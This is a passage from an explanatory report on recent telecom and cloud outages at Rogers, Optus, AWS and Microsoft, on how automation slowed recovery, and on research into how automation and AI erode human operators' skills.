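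Optus could not do the whole reset remotely. In iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*, the company's head of networks, Lambo Kanagaratnam, said that about 100 devices at 14 locations needed a reboot. Optus also had to coordinate with Nokia, which managed the network under contract and had staff at two places in India. Kanagaratnam said that Nokia was involved from the beginning, and there is no public evidence that the arrangement slowed the repair. But many of the people who worked on the network every day were on a different continent from the routers that needed restarting.

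By 2 p.m. Optus had restored 98% of its mobile sites, and by 4 p.m. service was back for 99% of customers. The engineers began looking for the root cause only after that. They had known that a reset would restore the network without fully knowing why it had failed, which was enough because the network stayed up afterward. At Rogers, the network would probably have failed again after a restart alone, so the engineers there had to find the missing filter first.

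Optus had prepared for smaller failures. In one exercise, it had simulated the loss of Western Australia and assessed an attack on an exchange in South Australia. It regularly ran 42 tests of its backup systems, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*, and had finished its latest major review of the network's architecture only a month before the outage. Some staff had SIM cards from other operators. But Kanagaratnam told the Senate that Optus had no plan for an outage on that scale because it had not contemplated losing 90 routers together. The tests checked whether one part of the network could take over from another, so they could not show what would happen if every part reacted to the same event in the same way.

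Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of the Australian telecom regulator, led a separate government review. The technical cause of the outage was outside its scope, but one of its 18 recommendations was that operators should be able to reach and run their management tools remotely even when the core network has failed. The Australian Government (2024) agreed, and noted that Optus had said it was already putting this in place.

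### Emergency calls on a network that looked alive

A mobile phone that can't find its own network can usually make an emergency call through another operator's. In both outages, many phones still found their own network because the radio masts kept transmitting after the core behind them had failed.

At Rogers the whole radio network stayed up, so customers' phones did not automatically switch to Bell or Telus for 9-1-1 calls. Some newer phones were able to switch by themselves, and some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks when the core came back for short periods. Removing the SIM card could also have made a phone look for another network, but Rogers did not tell people this during the outage. Rogers took 3 hours and 56 minutes to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks. Public alerts to its mobile customers also failed, and the first successful one came almost 36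 hours after the deletion.

Optus masts had an automatic defence called wilting: they stopped transmitting if they lost contact with the core network, so that phones would search for another network. The 4G and 5G masts stopped transmitting during the outage, but some 3G equipment stayed on. The Bean review concluded that phones near this 3G equipment had probably stayed connected to it and failed to reach Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. At 6:33 a.m., well into the outage, Optus issued a statement saying that customers could still call Triple Zero.

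Optus told the Senate that 228 emergency calls had failed, and soon corrected this to 229. In January 2024 it raised the figure to at least 2,697, because its earlier search of its records had used the wrong parameter. After a large outage, Australian operators must check on the welfare of people whose emergency calls failed, and Optus had used the shorter list for those checks.

Optus and Telstra, the country's largest operator, both said that Optus customers could not have roamed onto another network for ordinary service, because that network would have needed the failed core to confirm who they were. Bean therefore focused on the masts, and recommended requiring operators to wilt any mast that loses its connection to the core. This kind of automation is useful in a recovery plan because it protects callers while engineers are still locked out, but it only works if each mast can detect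 the failure and shut down without instructions from the core.

### The September 2025 failure that nobody noticed

Optus had another emergency-call failure on 18 September 2025. Its network as a whole kept running, which made the fault much harder to see.

Optus was upgrading a firewall at its Regency Park exchange in South Australia. It gave Nokia the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose and approved a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls, according to RNZ (2025). The work left an important gateway "locked" overnight, with the last step planned for the following night, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025). RNZ reports that ordinary calls took another path but emergency calls did not.

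The failure lasted almost 14 hours. In that time, 605 people tried to call Triple Zero and only 150 calls connected, according to ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage*. RNZ links two deaths to the failure. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to learn of the problem, so the repair must have taken roughly an hour, which is consistent with simply reversing the night's work.

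An engineer or AI agent watching Optus's overall call success rate would have seen a normal day. Optus carries up to 51.3 million mobile calls on a typical day. About 455 people could not get through to Triple Zero, or roughly one for every 100,000 of those calls. To detect the fault, Optus needed a separate alarm for emergency calls or a test call to Triple Zero after the upgrade.

Kerry Schott, who led a review that Optus commissioned, found at least ten mistakes and concluded that the necessary procedures existed but people had not followed them properly. She said the "real tragedy" included both the first technical error and the long failure to recognise and respond to warning signs, ChannelNews reports. According to The Nightly, she also criticised the poor flow of information between parts of the company.

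Optus's chairman promised financial penalties and, in some cases, dismissal, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Penalties may make staff more careful but may also discourage them from speaking up early. When any of several recent changes could have caused an outage, an early admission like the Facebook engineer's can save hours of searching.

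### Access, knowledge and rollback compared

The three failures differ in what the operator lost:

| Outage | Access | Knowledge | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | Lost with the core; staff had to travel to the routers | About 14 hours to find the cause | Possible, but staff did not know which change to undo |
| Optus, 2023 | Partly lost; staff visited 14 sites | About 6 hours to find a repair that worked | Staff undid their own changes, with no effect |
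| Optus, 2025 | Apparently kept | About 13 hours to learn that calls were failing | Apparently quick once staff knew |

At Rogers these losses were linked. Engineers could not read the routers' logs because they could not reach the routers, and without the logs they could not tell which change to undo. Better access would therefore have helped with all three. Diagnosis would still have taken time, because the engineers had several changes to consider and were concentrating on the wrong routers.

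The 2023 Optus outage was more a failure of knowledge, part of which began long before that morning. Nobody on the team knew that the routers would, by default, disconnect themselves at a certain limit. An out-of-band connection to every site would have saved engineers the journeys and perhaps some of the six hours, but they would still have been looking for a mechanism they did not know existed. Teams can find such a default in advance by reading the configuration closely or flooding a test network to see what happens. They may do less of this when a contractor or an automated system manages the settings.

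About half of each national outage passed before anyone knew what to do. AI could help most during that time. Software that compared router alarms with recent changes might have detected that the Rogers core began to fail two minutes after someone deleted a filter. But it would have needed a way to collect those alarms while the core was down, which Rogers did not have.

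## The Amazon outage of 2025 and the Microsoft outage of 2026, when automation hindered repair

Engineers at Rogers and Optus had to travel to routers they could no longer log in to. Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 and Microsoft in November 2026 apparently had less trouble reaching their equipment, but the AWS outage still lasted about 14 and a half hours and the Microsoft outage almost 24. In both cases, automation meant to keep the service running took healthy machines out of use, and engineers could not repair or undo the damage in their usual ways.

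Neither company describes its outage as an AI failure. AWS blames a race condition, an error that appears only when two programs happen to act in a particular order. Microsoft blames a defect in Windows and says AI agents were not involved, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026).

### How AWS's software deleted the plan in use

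AWS rents computing power to other companies. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services use. The DNS record for the database's main address in that region had become empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the record became empty.

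DynamoDB uses hundreds of thousands of DNS records to direct requests to a large set of load balancers, which spread work over many servers. The records change constantly as AWS adds capacity and hardware fails, so software maintains them. A program called the DNS Planner checks the load balancers and periodically writes a plan for which ones should receive traffic and in what proportion. A second program, the DNS Enactor, copies the plan into AWS's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in different parts of the region, so that one can continue if another fails.

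Before it starts, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the addresses one after another. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan, starts applying it, and runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to every address.
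3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check is out of date by now, so nothing stops it.
4. Enactor B runs a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than 150. This removes plan 100, which is now in use, and every network address listed in it.

The third step alone would probably have done little harm, because many of the load balancers in the old plan may still have been working and an Enactor would soon have applied a newer plan. The record became empty only when the clean-up deleted the old plan. AWS could have prevented the outage by checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing, or by checking that a plan was not in use before deleting it.

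AWS says the deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan, so the automation could not repair the record. AWS does not explain exactly why, but perhaps each Enactor needed to compare its new plan with the current one, which no longer existed. Having three Enactors did not help because all three depended on the same damaged information. The extra Enactors were a safeguard against broken machines, but the race could not have happened with only one.

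People therefore had to repair the record by hand. They identified DynamoDB's DNS as the source of the problem after 50 minutes. At 1:15 a.m. temporary fixes reconnected some internal services and repaired "key internal tooling", which AWS says unblocked the rest of the recovery. Some of the tools had evidently depended on the database the engineers were trying to restore, another circular dependency. By 2:25 a.m. the engineers had restored all the DNS information, and customers' computers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their stored copies of the bad record expired.

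Customers had also lost some of their own means of recovery. Some could not sign in to the AWS console, the website where they manage their systems, even to reach regions that were working. They also could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. AWS had moved its support site to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information was returning invalid data, so the site blocked legitimate users. AWS had built a bypass for this system, but it worked only when the system failed to respond.

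### The server launches that had no recovery procedure

Engineers fixed the DNS fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage. Most of the remaining time went on problems the fault had caused elsewhere.

The worst disruption was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not launch new ones. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that the machine is under its control, and renews it every few minutes. Renewals needed the DynamoDB database, so while it was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and EC2 could not put new virtual servers on a machine without one.

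When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. In what AWS calls congestive collapse, the work took so long that requests timed out before the program finished them, and each timeout added another request to the queue.

An example with invented figures shows why the program could not catch up by itself. Suppose 100,000 machines request a lease at once, the program handles 100 requests a second, and each request expires after five minutes. The program grants 30,000 leases in the first five minutes. The other 70,000 requests then expire, and those machines ask again. If the program processes the expired requests first, that takes almost 12 minutes, and by then the new requests have expired too. The program can continue this way indefinitely without granting another lease. If engineers empty the queue and admit no more than 30,000 requests at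 a time, the same program finishes in about 17 minutes.

AWS's engineers eventually did something similar, but they had to work it out during the outage because AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. They tried several other measures first, working carefully to avoid causing more damage. At 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after the database returned, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management servers, which cleared the queues. Every machine had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

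New servers could now launch, but many had no network connection because the software that distributes network settings had its own backlog. Engineers cleared that backlog by 10:36 a.m. and lifted the last limits on launches at 1:50 p.m.

AWS is now building tests of how the lease system recovers, as well as how it handles a heavy load. These tests are useful because a service can run for years without having to renew all its leases at once, so even engineers who know it well may never have seen it restart from that condition.

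### When AWS switched its automation off

The half-connected servers disrupted the load balancers. An automatic health check tested each new server before its network settings had arrived and removed it from service when it didn't respond. The next check might succeed and bring it back. This constant switching overloaded the checking system, which triggered a larger automatic response that took load-balancing capacity in whole parts of the region out of use. Customers' connections failed because too little healthy equipment remained.

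AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic failover, which returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., soon after EC2 recovered.

Turning the software off risked leaving broken equipment in service, but it was a good choice here because most of the equipment that the software had removed was healthy. Someone had to recognise this, have the authority to override the software, and know that the service could run without it. The override came 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first alert. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, so that a false alarm does less damage before anyone responds.

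Amazon Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, had a similar problem. When a server's credentials expired, automation tried to replace the server but could not launch a new one. This left the customer's whole cluster marked as "modifying", a state in which it could not answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m., but did not finish restoring the clusters until 4:05 the next morning, nearly 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

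AWS also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide, although the race condition had damaged only one region. It said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the two systems back on. This was prudent because the same software ran in other regions, but AWS calls the automation crucial for adding capacity and dealing with broken hardware. An operator can safely shut down such automation only if its staff have another way to do the work. The same would apply to a network run by AI agents, and the longer the agents had done the work, the harder it would be to maintain an alternative.

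### How Microsoft's traffic failover spread a Windows defect

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. The failure also disrupted Teams, the Copilot AI assistant and other Microsoft 365 services. People in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026).

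Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, traces the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers through which users connect to Exchange Online. The defect existed only in a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from standard Windows. It made servers stop responding under increased load, and three conditions exposed it together:

- planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers available;
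- Microsoft had shifted Teams traffic onto the Exchange Online gateways;
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft says the gateways could normally have handled this combination. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the servers, to an unrelated fault the day before, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). In the final report, it changed the cause to planned maintenance.

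The defect came from a Windows fix that Microsoft had begun installing on the gateways in July. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble. Microsoft had missed the defect in laboratory tests because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, while the defect was worse on newer servers with many processor cores. Rogers could be misled in the same way because it now lets laboratory results lower a change's risk rating.

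When the first gateways stopped responding, software automatically sent their traffic to the healthy ones. The extra load triggered the same defect in the servers that received it, and they locked up too. As with the Optus routers, a defence designed for single failures made a shared failure worse. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding. Barriers meant to contain the failure within one region did not work.

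Suppose 100 identical servers normally share the traffic equally. With 14 missing, each of the other 86 has to carry about 16% more than usual, and with 80 missing, each of the remaining 20 receives five times its normal share. If a server locks up at 1.3 times its normal share (an invented threshold), at least 77 working servers are needed to carry all the traffic. If engineers restarted ten servers and admitted all the traffic, those ten would lock up again. Engineers have to bring back most of the servers together or hold back most of the traffic.

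### Microsoft's repair attempts

The times below come from Office Watch's copy of the preliminary report and from the summary of the final report in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins installing the faulty Windows fix |
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the Exchange Online gateways |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
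| 12 November, by about 18:20 | More than 80% of the gateways have stopped responding |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing a repair |
| 13 November, 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The impact on users ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Restarting the gateways failed because the built-up traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back online. Microsoft could not route Exchange Online's traffic around the gateways "for scale reasons". The usual rollback tools did not help because the faulty change was months old.

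Engineers then prepared a targeted fix that restored the affected code to its earlier working state. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) describes how they took groups of servers offline, installed the fix, restarted the servers and gradually returned them to use. They began with Asia-Pacific, then moved to Europe. Some customers received email well before the outage officially ended. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) reports that his organisation's email began arriving again after nearly 18 hours.

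Microsoft had extended the delivery time limit for incoming messages, and early accounts said no email had been lost. But the final report acknowledges that some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Restoring the servers did not recover those messages.

### When automation destroys what a rollback needs

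At AWS, the automation deleted the plan that was in use. Microsoft still had the old code, but its normal tools could not restore it. A timed rollback would not have helped, because engineers would have confirmed the July change months before it caused visible trouble.

An earlier Microsoft outage, which kept people from signing in to Office 365, shows the problem more directly. Microsoft normally releases a change in stages, beginning with a test group. According to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, a defect in the deployment system sent an update to every group at once. An automatic rollback began within minutes, but the defect had also corrupted the deployment system's records, which the rollback needed. Staff had to reverse the update manually, which made the outage much longer.

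In another case, an Azure outage in October 2025, Microsoft still had a "last known good" configuration and redeployed it, according to CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. The outage lasted eight hours even so, which shows that having a tested configuration to restore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

These cases suggest that software that changes a network should not have permission to delete or alter the copies kept for recovery. How long those copies are kept also matters. If software writes a new configuration every minute and keeps the latest 20, the copies go back only 20 minutes. AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes to locate their fault, and Microsoft's defect had been in place for more than three months. An operator could keep one tested version from each week or month, stored where routine clean-up will not delete it.

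Old versions go out of date, however. A DNS plan from last month might send traffic to load balancers that no longer exist. When information changes this quickly, staff also need a tool that can build a new, simple plan without the normal automation. If an AI agent adjusted a network all day, its saved configurations would go out of date just as quickly. If it also had permission to delete old configurations, it could repeat the AWS failure, though neither outage tested an agent.

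### The Code Red memos

Microsoft's difficulties were partly organisational. In internal memos seen by Reuters, whose story Claims Journal published, vice president Amanda Silver said engineers had worked in a "fog of war". They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats and struggled to keep track of each other's theories and decisions. The data they needed to diagnose the outage was scattered across several internal tracking systems.

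The 11,000 messages averaged about one every eight seconds over the outage, more than anyone could follow while repairing servers. The engineers were also relying on Teams, which the outage had partly disrupted. Teams chats kept working for most people, but a somewhat different failure could have left Microsoft's staff unable to talk to each other, as happened at Rogers.

Jason Henderson, who runs the core Microsoft 365 services, called the outage the most damaging to customers in Exchange Online's history and declared a "Code Red", making the response his team's highest priority. Microsoft now aims to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour. Its five areas of work include load shedding (turning away some requests so servers can handle the rest), dividing traffic by region, and faster recovery. It also plans to use AI agents to help engineers interpret data about the condition of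 its systems.

Another executive, Charles Lamanna, told a Code Red review that the component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Castro (2026), in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*, takes this to mean that tolerable failures had accumulated over about a decade. If so, Microsoft may have been too reassured by them, as Rogers was by its earlier upgrades. But site reliability engineers often give a service a yearly allowance of downtime, so Lamanna's reported words could also mean that this one outage used up ten years of it.

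Henderson also complained that urgent repairs took too long to reach every server, including a recent one that took five or six days. For the most urgent security problems, he wants Microsoft to install a repair safely worldwide within an hour of detection. That is understandable, because attackers can exploit a flaw while a repair is waiting, but an hour leaves little time to test the repair in one region before it reaches the others. The sign-in outage happened when a faulty update reached every group at once.

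Senator Mark Warner's office blamed that month's other outages on hurried patching of flaws that AI had discovered. Bank chief executives and the National Security Agency had told Congress the same, according to a Washington Sun report that Forlini cites. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches". Bank of America was under real pressure to patch, and had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. But the public evidence is mostly statements by officials and executives, and includes no technical account that connects a particular patch to a particular bank's outage. It is also uncertain whether outages were unusually frequent. Walker reports that the website Downdetector received more US problem reports in the week to 16 November than in any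 other week that year, but counted only three major outages in 30 days, against a usual five. Microsoft's outage doesn't fit the explanation well, since its faulty fix dated from July and no published account describes it as a response to a flaw found by AI.

### Would AI agents have shortened the outage?

An agent could have helped with the problem Silver described by reading all 11 chats, collecting data from the separate tracking systems, and keeping a list of which theories engineers had tested and which repairs had failed. Engineers who joined after ten hours could then have caught up without reading thousands of messages. An agent that only reads and reports cannot overload a server or install the wrong fix.

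George Gerchow, a security executive quoted by Castro, sees the outage as a problem of people and process as well as code. He thinks a fault that should take hours to repair can take a full day when the people working on it don't all see the same information. This is a reason to give them a shared source of information, but an AI agent is only one way to do that. Microsoft could also combine its tracking systems, keep a single record of decisions, and appoint someone to maintain that record. An agent would need access to the same scattered data, so Microsoft would have to do some of this work even if it used one.

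Landymore (2026) bases the sceptical case in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* on earlier incidents at Meta and Amazon in which AI agents malfunctioned or people used them recklessly. Those incidents are a stronger warning about agents that can change systems than about agents that help with diagnosis. Landymore also notes that Microsoft has cut thousands of jobs in the past year and is offering buyouts to 60,000 more employees. If agents replace experienced engineers, fewer people will be able to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

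A wrong diagnosis could do harm even if the agent can't act on it, because a confident summary might focus a whole team on the wrong machines. The Rogers engineers made that mistake without AI. People working in separate chats may at least pursue different theories. The agent should therefore show the measurements behind each conclusion and keep rejected theories visible.

The agent also has to keep working during the outage, which Copilot did not do reliably. Microsoft has not said publicly where its agents will run. They would be more dependable if they ran outside Microsoft 365 and collected their data by a separate path.

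Even with a perfect diagnosis, engineers would have missed the one-hour target. They began installing the repair 15 hours after the outage started, and users were affected for almost nine hours more. Better diagnosis might have shortened the first 15 hours, although some of that time was spent on failed restarts and preparing the fix. It would have done little to shorten the remaining hours, when engineers had to repair servers in groups and keep waiting traffic from overwhelming the servers. Load shedding, working barriers between regions and a faster way to restore old code directly address that later stage. These measures would also help if the agents were unavailable or wrong, so they deserve priority.

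## Studies of what automation does to manual skill

When AWS's software could not repair the DNS record it had emptied, people repaired it by hand. Engineers who have spent years watching software do such work may be slower at it or unable to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, and researchers have since tested parts of her warning on pilots, doctors and programmers, but apparently not on network engineers.

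### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries such as chemical production. It describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Manual control skills get worse without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshot and had to keep correcting. An experienced operator who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner. She may not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from her own clumsy correction. She also takes over when something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work,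 which takes more skill than normal operation.

Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Bainbridge argues that operators learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, and that they won't remember much from classroom teaching. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

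Someone who has not been running the process also doesn't know its current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have time to do this.

Closer monitoring won't solve the problem, because even motivated people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Software has to raise the alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a closed loop might keep moving traffic away from a failing link until no spare capacity remained, and engineers would see normal service until shortly before the network collapsed.

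Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in. Her paper draws on other people's studies and does not estimate how fast skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

### From control rooms to software

Google accepts the argument in its handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of running large services with software engineering methods. The chapter on automation warns that as software takes over daily work, staff react more slowly and their mental picture of the system goes out of date. It adds that the manual controls may also disappear. Staff may then be unable to do what designers assume they still can, however well they are trained.

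Google still favours automation because of what it has gained from it. The team that ran its advertising databases used to take 30 to 90 minutes to switch a database to a backup by hand. In 2009 the team finished a program that made 95% of these switches in under 30 seconds. The team's routine work fell by 95%, and nobody was woken up any more when a single database failed.

Google had less success automating the setup of new computing clusters. New employees used to do this work, which taught them how Google's services fitted together. Google later gave the job of running the setup automation to a separate team. The automation fell behind as the systems involved changed more than a thousand times a day, and the people who ran into its bugs were no longer experts on the services. Google eventually made each service's team responsible for its setup automation again.

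The handbook also points out that engineers come to understand a process deeply by automating it. This is a good reason to expect software engineers to lose less skill than plant operators, who usually did not build their own automation. It is a weaker reason if AI writes the automation. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, which engineers then approve.

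Automation can quickly take away most of an engineer's practice. Suppose ten engineers share 200 faults a year, of which ten are hard. Each engineer handles about 19 routine faults and one hard one. If automation then handles 95% of the faults, the ten that remain will mostly be hard, because software does best with known types of fault. Each engineer still gets about one hard fault a year, but loses the routine work that kept her in practice. The average time between faults for each engineer grows from less than three weeks to a year.

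Some engineers will get even less practice. If each of the ten faults goes at random to one of the ten engineers, the chance that a particular engineer gets none is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so three or four members of the team can expect to go a whole year without handling a fault. The operator could keep only two engineers, who would handle five faults each, but a team of two is far too small for a national outage. Optus had about 150 engineers and technicians working directly on its failure in 2023.

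### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, switching off different parts of the automation and counting the pilots' errors. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

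The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed from the assigned course only once in 48 assignments. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

Navigating without the computer went much worse. All 16 pilots had trained to do it, but none still practised it. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. The others could mostly still operate the older radio equipment, but they did not keep track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next.

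The researchers also gave the pilots false instrument readings and disabled the warnings. Nearly everyone noticed something was wrong. But when one heading indicator gave a false reading, only nine of the 16 pilots diagnosed the fault, even though the cockpit had other heading indicators that worked. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

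Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That may be right, but a correlation among 16 pilots can't rule out the reverse, that pilots who are weaker at navigation find it harder to follow the automation.

The study also had no measurements from before these pilots began flying automated aircraft, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that partly fills this gap, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at remembering procedures, tracking their position and recognising abnormal situations.

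### Lost skill or lost attention?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

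*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients differed between the two periods, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

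A better objection is that the doctors' workload increased. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those that used AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have been using AI, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase as a possible source of error.

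*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. But these doctors had not found more polyps with AI, so they may hardly have relied on it, in which case using it would have done little to erode their skill.

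Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors had lost attention or motivation more than ability. That would be more reassuring for medicine than for networks, because in an outage automation fails while engineers are still used to relying on it, and they have hours rather than months to adjust. The Polish study is closer to that situation, though its evidence is weaker.

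### Engineers who never learned the manual way

The pilots and most of the doctors had learned their work before automation took over part of it. Bainbridge's concern about later generations applies to people who learn with the automation already in place.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant, and then everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging (finding and explaining errors). The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, which probably taught them more.

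Results also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The groups were very small and participants chose their own methods, so the better scorers may have been more motivated. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it could not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

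Results from other experiments differ on whether AI harms learning on average, but they show a similar difference between ways of using it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had studied with an AI assistant did better, and most of their advantage lasted a week. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

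If this pattern holds for network engineers, a trainee could learn from an AI agent that explains a fault to her. If the agent instead repaired the fault overnight, she would learn even less than the programmers who had AI write all their code, because she would never see the problem. Shen and Tamkin also expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, but they did not test this.

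### Which skills an outage needs

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well network engineers work by hand after automation has started handling their routine faults. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) comes close. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a cloud network where AI resolves 96.6% of the incidents that qualify for automatic repair. The paper lists loss of skill among engineers' worries and proposes that they become teachers and governors of the AI. It measures repair times, the kinds of incident the AI can handle, the serious incidents the AI has caused (none) and the working time freed, but not what the engineers can still do without the AI.

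The experiments in other fields therefore have to serve as a rough guide, and they measure different abilities:

| What people can lose | What the experiments found | Where a network outage requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skill | Mostly intact in the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues | Connecting to a router's maintenance port and entering commands |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Often poor in the same pilots; programmers learned less of it with AI in the experiment by Shen and Tamkin | Working out that a deleted filter had crashed the Rogers core |
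| Knowledge of the current state | Pilots lost track of their position; little other evidence | Knowing what the automation changed overnight and which changes are still in force |

The result on hand skill offers limited reassurance about networks, because steering an aircraft is a physical habit, while an engineer at a router's command line has to remember the right commands in the right order. That task is closer to the procedures that pilots forgot within four months. The colonoscopy studies measured the ability to spot something on a screen, which alarms usually do for network engineers.

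Slow diagnosis prolonged the outages at Rogers and Optus. There is no evidence that automation had weakened their engineers' skills, but the delays show how badly slow diagnosis can harm a network operator.

Researchers have studied engineers' knowledge of a network's current state the least. One hint comes from *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), in which 85% of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after a session, compared with 48% of those who had used it. An engineer would presumably know even less about a configuration that an agent wrote while she slept. Training can't fix this because the configuration may change again tomorrow, so she has to rely on a record of recent changes.

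### How Ukrainian crews restored power by hand

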